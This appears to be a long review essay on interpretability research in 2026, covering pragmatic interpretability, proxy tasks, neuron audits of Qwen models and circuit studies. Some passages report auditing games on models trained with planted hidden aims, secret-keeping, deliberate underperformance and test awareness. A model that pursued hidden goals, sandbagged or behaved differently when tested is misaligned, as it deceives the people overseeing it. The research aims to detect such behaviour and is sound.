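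A July 2026 audit shows why the control is needed. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted aims in language models, such as promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then trained a dictionary on the part of the activations that a shared reference dictionary could not explain. Features near the top of the results corresponded to the planted aims and were on average 5 to 22 times as active on the relevant texts as on harmless ones. However, those texts included answers in which the models openly pursued the aims, so anyone reading them could have noticed the aims without the dictionary.

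Other results are more encouraging. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In three tests on models that keep a secret, the trained model beat earlier white-box methods every time and matched or beat the best black-box method on two. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming.

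All these games use behaviours that researchers planted with narrow training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method, cautions that the results depend on how the researchers trained the model and may not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. For now, the games show that researchers can measure usefulness well enough to find that their tools fall short, but not how those tools would perform on a real hidden goal.

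### Whether success on a proxy carries over

Every proxy task raises the same question about transfer. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that causal inference can help researchers say when success should carry over to new situations and when it may not. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder" of causal claims, with refusal of harmful requests as an example:

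1. Activations may predict whether a model refuses. This shows a correlation, which could exist even if the activations play no part in the decision.
2. Changing the activations may change how often the model refuses. This shows a causal effect under the conditions tested.
3. For a particular prompt that got past the model's defences, a certain change might have made the model refuse. This is a claim about what would have happened in that one case.

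Evidence for one step does not establish the next. Google DeepMind cites its finding that refusal depends on a single direction as a claim that passed a real test, because it correctly predicted that removing the direction would make models comply. In Joshi and colleagues' view, this kind of experiment belongs on the second step. It does not show that the direction is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new kinds of attack.

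They also ask whether the evidence can distinguish between rival explanations, which it cannot do if two properties always change together. This may be a problem for the test-awareness vector. If the prompt that suggests a test is also less realistic than the other prompt, the vector could represent either property. Researchers would need realistic tests, and unrealistic prompts that are not tests, to tell them apart.

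Google DeepMind accepts that proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways the proxy could stop tracking the larger goal, and to change the proxy when it does. *Balancing rigor and utility a review of a pragmatic vision* supports the programme but sees misleading proxies as its main risk, because a measure tends to become less reliable the harder people optimize for it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* goes further and argues that researchers who try to pursue both understanding and a measurable result will end up pursuing only the measurable result.

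The team's best answer to that last criticism is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Researchers can predict the smallest prompt change that will stop a behaviour, as they did with the shutdowns, and then test the prediction. This doesn't solve the problem of transfer, but reverse engineering has the same problem, since an explanation of a current model may not help with later ones.

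A commenter on the essay gave an example where a proxy might fail. Writing the first words of a model's answer for it is a good way to extract secrets today, but more capable models will probably notice the trick. The commenter would rather test methods on models that researchers have taught about the trick. Someone who replied agreed that such a model could be useful for testing one specific prediction, but doubted that open exploration of an artificial model would reveal much about real ones.

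### Whether the field is giving up

Another objection is that a focus on near-term results will discourage people from looking for complete solutions. A researcher whom other commenters call Richard argued that the most important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody can work out their benefits in advance. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world before inventing them. Richard also complained that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve the problem of misaligned AI, and saw pragmatic interpretability as another step in that direction.

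Rohin Shah replied that many people believe incremental work can substantially reduce the risk, and that most progress in the world happens this way. He thinks methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Richard then clarified that he did not consider pragmatic interpretability a central example of giving up. He wants more work that reveals something fundamental about intelligence and that people can know will succeed before they rely on it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether partial protections are worth pursuing when nobody can guarantee they will be enough.

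In the essay, Nanda and his co-authors respond to the charge that they are giving up. They say that, strictly speaking, they are giving up on complete reverse engineering, but not on making advanced AI go well, which they think is possible without it. They agree that some of the field should pursue basic science but disagree among themselves about how much. They aim their advice at the next person deciding what to work on, because they believe too many researchers already choose their work out of curiosity.

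That last argument depends on how many people are doing each kind of work, which Google DeepMind says is hard to judge. The team thinks most of the field favours curiosity-driven science, but is less sure how many people are trying to reverse-engineer whole models. If very few are, there is a stronger case for letting them continue.

### Studying models from the top down

A more fundamental criticism is that neurons and circuits are the wrong place to start. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare AI models to the weather and human minds. Meteorologists do not track every molecule in the atmosphere, and psychologists rarely explain behaviour neuron by neuron. In such systems, many weak interactions produce patterns that are easier to study directly than to derive from the parts.

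They also argue that a useful explanation would have to be impossibly short. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can keep only a paragraph or so in mind. If a paragraph could describe the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a much simpler model. A summary also leaves out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. Google DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task, and the parts they had identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers delete whole layers, which suggests that individual parts are a poor guide to the whole. They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across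 many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens those patterns.

Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict. Even Ryan Greenblatt's standard allows an explanation too long for anyone to read, as long as people can get answers from it. The argument about unusual cases also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary of a model than a circuit is.

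Google DeepMind offers a partial reply. The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made good progress on understanding the structure but little on the rules of thumb. The team is willing to leave the messy part unexplained, or to put limits on how much it can matter. This picture explains how circuits can be real but incomplete, but accepting it means conceding a good deal to Hendrycks and Hiscott, because dangerous exceptions could be in the unexplained part.

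The two sides are also closer in practice than in their arguments. The vector that changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour was one pattern across many neurons, and it required no knowledge of circuits. A reader's comment below the article describes a method in between. The reader reports that in a small Llama model trained on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, 13 of 15 features from a sparse autoencoder had no real effect on the model's predictions, but three groups of features that tend to be active together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is one person's account of a small study, but it shows that people can combine low-level parts into higher-level patterns without choosing one level at the start.

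### Locating, repairing and certifying a fault

Debuggability is a stricter practical standard, based on how engineers deal with software faults. It requires researchers to locate the mechanism behind a fault, repair it, and certify that the repair works on every input in a limited set. A steering vector that reduces a problem on the tested prompts would not be enough.

Suppose a small model sometimes closes a Python string with the wrong quotation mark. The researchers first choose a set of inputs, $D$, such as all lines of 20 tokens drawn from a list of 100. They look for the mechanism responsible and then search $D$ for counterexamples. These could be lines where the mistake occurs without the mechanism, or where the mechanism is active and no mistake follows. Next they change the mechanism. If $M$ is the original model, $M'$ the repaired one and $B$ the set of faulty outputs, they finally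 have to prove that

$$\text{for every } x \in D: \quad M'(x) \notin B, \quad \text{and } M'(x) = M(x) \text{ whenever } M(x) \notin B$$

The first condition means that the fault is gone, and the second means that the repair has not changed anything that already worked. Even this small set contains $10^{40}$ lines, too many to test, so the researchers need a mathematical proof. A good explanation of the mechanism is useful for constructing one.

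The standard avoids old disputes over whether an explanation must be unique or cover the whole model, because it requires neither. It would not matter that a network computing XOR fits thousands of descriptions, as long as the proof covers every input in $D$. The standard does require much more certainty than a proxy task does, over a range of inputs that researchers state in advance.

Proofs of this kind are still very hard to produce for language models, partly because attention is difficult to verify mathematically. Even for the tiny transformers that Gross and colleagues studied, small errors in the explanation could ruin the guarantee. The guarantee also depends heavily on the choice of $D$. A certificate for ordinary Python code would not rule out a fault that appears only in another programming language, and researchers looking for a hidden objective usually do not know which inputs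 would reveal it.

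## Neurons read one by one in large language models, 2026

Superposition was one of the reasons Google DeepMind's team gave for no longer trying to explain whole models. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped to popularise the superposition hypothesis, said he now thought it was mostly wrong. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons in modern models have one main function, and that researchers can study them directly without first training a dictionary to untangle them. He presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

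If he is right, researchers could catalogue a model's own neurons instead of an autoencoder's approximation of them, and so avoid reconstruction error.

### The cat and car neuron

One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 article that made it the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. When he went back to the images that activate it, he asked for the first time what single feature they might all share, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes.

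Other images support him. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Someone who thought of it as a cat-and-car neuron probably would not have predicted the response to pool tables.

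Cammarata has since softened the claim. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. The V shape may explain why the network grouped cats with cars, but predicting the neuron's activity might still require knowing about both.

The same 2020 article gave a second famous example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as the network storing the car feature wherever there was room, so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind. This shows how little evidence supported the original argument, but it doesn't show what larger networks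 do.

His retraining experiments are better evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. When he retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. If a shortage of neurons made a network combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have been the most confusing. However, Cammarata made these judgements himself, and a network that sorts photographs may need far fewer concepts than a language model.

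### Recursive generalization against superposition

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalization, in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing gradually extends to related things. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step is small, but "iy" and "do it yourself" have no obvious connection, so someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic.

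He bases this partly on watching neurons change during training. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, followed the least understandable neurons he could find, and saw them begin responding to things related to what they already responded to. He thinks that even these neurons did not respond to a random mix of things.

The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron in a leading language model. The neuron mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to web addresses in Base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found a neuron that responded to an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

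The two explanations lead to different predictions. If a network combines concepts in one neuron merely because they rarely occur together, many other combinations would have worked equally well, so knowing one of a neuron's meanings helps little in predicting the others. If neurons gain meanings by generalizing, each new meaning should be linked to an earlier one, and researchers should be able to find the link by looking at earlier stages of training.

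The danger is that people are good at finding links after the fact. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay about Cammarata's work, Dean Ball invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. Ball uses this example to show how a neuron can make sense once people stop imposing their own categories on it. But it also shows how a clever reader could find a link in almost any list. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators to look for patterns in BERT, and the annotators found them for 82% of random directions. A proposed link is much more convincing if it predicts new inputs, as the V shape did, or if researchers can see it form during training.

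Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, superposition may still occur elsewhere in a model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the claim that neurons have several meanings from the claim that a network uses more directions than it has dimensions. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. At most 1,600 of those vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so the rest must overlap with them even if every neuron has exactly one meaning.

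The two explanations may also be less opposed than Cammarata suggests. Prieto and colleagues argue that correlations between features affect how a network arranges them, so the arrangement need not be arbitrary even in superposition. A network could save space by giving features overlapping directions and still put related concepts close together.

### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Cammarata's main numbers for language models count poles instead of neurons. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

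$$n(x) = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The neuron then adds $n(x)$ times its own vector, $w$, to the stream. The first reading, $g \cdot x$, works as a gate. If it is 4, SiLU gives 3.93, and a second reading of 2 or −2 gives an activation of 7.86 or −7.86. If it is −4, SiLU gives −0.07, and the activation stays close to zero for both of those second readings.

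A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, where the neuron adds the opposite vector, $-w$. These two sides are called poles, and they can have different functions.

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They got similar results for other models, including the far larger Kimi K3.

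These figures depend on how far down a pole's range of activations the researchers look. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, but at lower activations it also responds to other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Researchers will count one job if they look only at the strongest responses, but if they look further down, they have to decide whether responding to steam engines is part of that job.

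Errors in the tools can also make neurons look less interpretable than they are. An automated tool flagged several unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it judged each activation only by the text before it, and missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata examined small samples more closely and estimates that about 97% of poles were free of arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations.

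Neel Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and IBTimes UK quotes him as saying the work is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata had already answered in the essay that no single score matters much. He says he had removed the overall figure and kept a rough one only because early reviewers felt lost without it. He cares more about why things share a neuron, and would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as having a small group of related meanings.

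That is a good reason not to argue about whether the figure should be 85% or 90%. It answers Nanda less well, because "related" has the same problem as "one job". In a stricter audit, annotators could judge whether meanings are related without knowing which came from real neurons and which from random directions. The share of random directions that passed would show how generous the criterion is.

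### From 1.7% to 90%

Opinion had been very different a few years earlier. Anthropic (2022) wrote that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to clean features. In 2023, the company rated neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

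The widely noted jump from 1.7% to 90% is between different models. Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project.

| Model | Year | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | Neurons with just one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
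| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The sample of 500 is large enough, because if 70% of a random sample that size pass, the figure for the whole model is probably between 66% and 74%. The model has stayed the same, so none of the increase can come from newer models having cleaner neurons.

The criteria changed between the first two rows. The 2023 project used language models to write descriptions and scored how well they worked, so a neuron with a clear meaning failed if its description was poor. The 2026 count includes any neuron in which a researcher with modern AI tools can see one main meaning. Better tools and an easier test could both have raised the figure, and nobody can tell from these two numbers how much each contributed. thezvi also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

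The last row also uses a smaller unit, the pole rather than the whole neuron. GPT-2 XL's neurons have no separate gate and cannot go far below zero, so each effectively has one pole. In Qwen3-32B, a neuron with one function at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole counts as two successes. If the two poles were independent and each had a 90% chance of passing, both would pass in 81% of neurons.

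### Predicting a neuron from its description

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLPs on each token.

The paper focuses less on whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike than on which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. It groups similar patterns of these connections into "modes". A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the rest, but the paper accepts that some are genuinely polysemantic.

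AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the researchers tested them in several ways. In the first test, called detection, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text.

Comparing against random text makes the test fairly easy. Even a vague description is enough to tell a passage about Denver from a random passage about baking bread. The test would be harder if the other passage were about Utah. Neurons don't fire on most text, so false alarms are more of a problem in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would have fired in only about 2% of the flagged passages.

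Simulation is a more demanding test. From the description alone, a language model predicts the neuron's activation on each token where it is highly active. The researchers first ablate the neuron and measure the damage to the model's predictions, then insert the predicted activations and see how much of the damage they repair. If $L$ is the loss, the score is roughly

$$\frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

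where $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the lowest loss that this kind of repair could reach. The descriptions recovered 73%. To take some invented numbers, suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.008 of that. The description would then undo about 0.0058, which is 73% of what was restorable and 58% of the total damage.

This is much better evidence than detection because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires and on which words. It also weights mistakes by how much they affect the model. Over a quarter of the restorable damage is still unexplained.

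In the last test, a language model used the description to write text that would activate the neuron. The text activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be very unlikely if the description were wrong about the neuron's main trigger. But the test can't show what a description leaves out. If the description mentions only Colorado, the model won't write about tornadoes, even if they also activate the neuron.

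### What weak activations could hide

All these results concern a neuron's strong activations, so how much they explain depends on whether the weak ones matter. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of their range. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the mixture-of-experts layers on each run of the model, the loss rose by 2.9%.

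Removing so many activations at once is a strong test, because the loss should have risen much more if large numbers of weak activations regularly combined to do something important. Researchers can therefore set aside most activations and still have a model that predicts ordinary text fairly well.

A rise of 2.9% is larger than it sounds, though. If loss again falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, it corresponds to

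$$1.029^{-20} \approx 56\%$$

of the original training compute. This is far better than the 10% that OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 preserved, but the comparison flatters neurons because the ablated model still uses its real activations for everything that remains. Replacing them with predictions from descriptions would probably raise the loss further.

An average loss can also hide rare failures. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2, and removing weak activations raises it to 12 on one token in 1,000. The model has become useless on those tokens, but its average loss has risen by only 0.01, or 0.5%. Those tokens might be the important ones for someone looking for a rare harmful behaviour.

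The companion paper has a section on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, which hints at such a problem. These are apparently cases where both of a neuron's readings are negative, so their product is small and positive. If a model needs these small activations back to reason, the cut has damaged reasoning more than the average loss suggests.

### What neurons add to the output

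Most descriptions of neurons start from the texts that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead looks at what neurons contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and published it on 23 November.

One neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron's output to the residual stream promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention "John".

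Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' output vectors with the J-lens, a method that finds which words an activation makes a model more likely to say. They checked the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers may be able to compare neurons in different parts of a model.

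The 1% figure is a narrower measure than Cammarata's audit, because a neuron could do different jobs in different texts without ever adding two unrelated concepts at once. The J-lens may also miss concepts that take more than one token. Still, the "John" neuron shows why a list of activating texts can make a neuron's role look less coherent than it is. It also fits Cammarata's more recent view of neurons, which Hyperdimensional quotes. He used to think of a neuron as standing for a noun, such as a car, and now asks what it lets through and what it keeps out.

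Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that models spread facts widely. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and researchers could make sense of them as a group even though no single neuron accounted for the answer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether reading individual neurons is useful. They had a Claude agent or a simple search choose relevant neurons in open models, with no extra training or labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. These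 are respectable results for a method that needs no extra training, though sparse autoencoders had also done worse than trained classifiers.

Neurons may have a clearer advantage in comparing two versions of a model. A fine-tuned model has the same neurons as the one it started from, so an auditor can check each neuron for changes. Shone and Dunlap report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models trained to have them. They also examined models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

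Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards the same practical emphasis. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but had shifted over the past year to work likely to help with safety within 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that investigators need to explain recent misbehaviour by AI systems and that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down.

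### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who catalogue neurons still have to show how the neurons work together. Before Cammarata's essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through neurons need about as few components as circuits traced through the features of sparse autoencoders.

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 others to test them. Their two measures correspond to Leo Gao's conditions that a circuit should be sufficient and necessary. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons came close to a perfect score on both.

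Earlier studies had made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoders, partly because they used the MLP's outputs to the residual stream, each of which combines the outputs of thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap by using a better method to estimate each neuron's importance.

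The researchers also traced how a model names the capital of the state containing a given city, a two-step question that Lindsey and colleagues had studied in Claude. Small groups of neurons represented steps such as going from the city to its state, and the researchers could change the answer by changing those neurons. The analysis required no transcoder and left no error terms.

Like Claude's attribution graphs, the method holds the attention weights fixed when estimating which neurons matter, so it cannot explain why the model attends to "secretaries" and not to "cars". The sentences also follow a few templates. Li and Subramani studied more varied tasks and found that few of the neurons that mattered on one example mattered across the task. A circuit of 200 neurons may therefore explain agreement in these sentences well without being the model's general mechanism for grammar.

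### Whether the whole is easier than a part

Cammarata concludes that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about. He compares the work to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, because each neuron connects to many others and a good description of one limits what its neighbours could be doing. Larger models have more neurons to explain, but those neurons are narrower and easier to recognise.

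Cammarata uses deception as an example. Someone who searches for a "deception" feature assumes that the model has one. The model may instead use many smaller parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour in different ways, and researchers would not know what to look for until they had examined those parts. With a map of the whole network, they could start from the parts that are there. Cammarata calls it highly speculative to hope that this approach could be most of what interpretability needs.

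thezvi quotes OpenAI employees who said the essay could be a major moment in scientific history, and another commentator who noticed that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, only thought it was fine.

The crossword comparison is reasonable as long as the descriptions are precise. In a crossword, a wrong letter in one word makes another word impossible, but a loose description of a neuron, such as "V shapes, including cats and cars", is compatible with almost anything its neighbours might do. Researchers could test the idea by hiding the texts that activate a neuron and asking an agent to predict the neuron's role from its neighbours' descriptions alone. If understanding some neurons makes others easier to understand, the predictions should improve as more of the network is described.

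The two early accounts of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects described individual neurons correctly but got the computation wrong. Neither explained how the neurons together produced the answer.

To test the explanation of modular addition, researchers replaced 433 neurons with their formulas at once, and the network still added correctly. That kind of test would settle the matter, but the 73% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B comes from a much easier one, repairing the damage from ablating a neuron. If every neuron were replaced with a simulation at once, small errors might cancel out, or they might grow from layer to layer, as they did when researchers followed long chains in Claude's attribution graphs.

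The unexplained neurons could matter too. If 3% of poles are unexplained and spread evenly, a circuit with 200 poles will contain six of them on average, and the chance that it contains none is $0.97^{200}$, or about 0.2%. A researcher could probably still follow the main steps of an ordinary task, but Greenblatt's standard requires that the unexplained remainder not be predictably more important than the rest, and counting clean poles cannot establish that.

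Nanda's main worry applies even to neurons with good descriptions. He told Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. His deliberately silly example illustrates a real gap, because describing each neuron separately does not explain what particular combinations do. Cammarata would presumably look for the answer in the later neurons that take the combination as input, and Tigges and colleagues have begun to trace such connections. This is a much larger job than describing neurons one at a time, since even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups.
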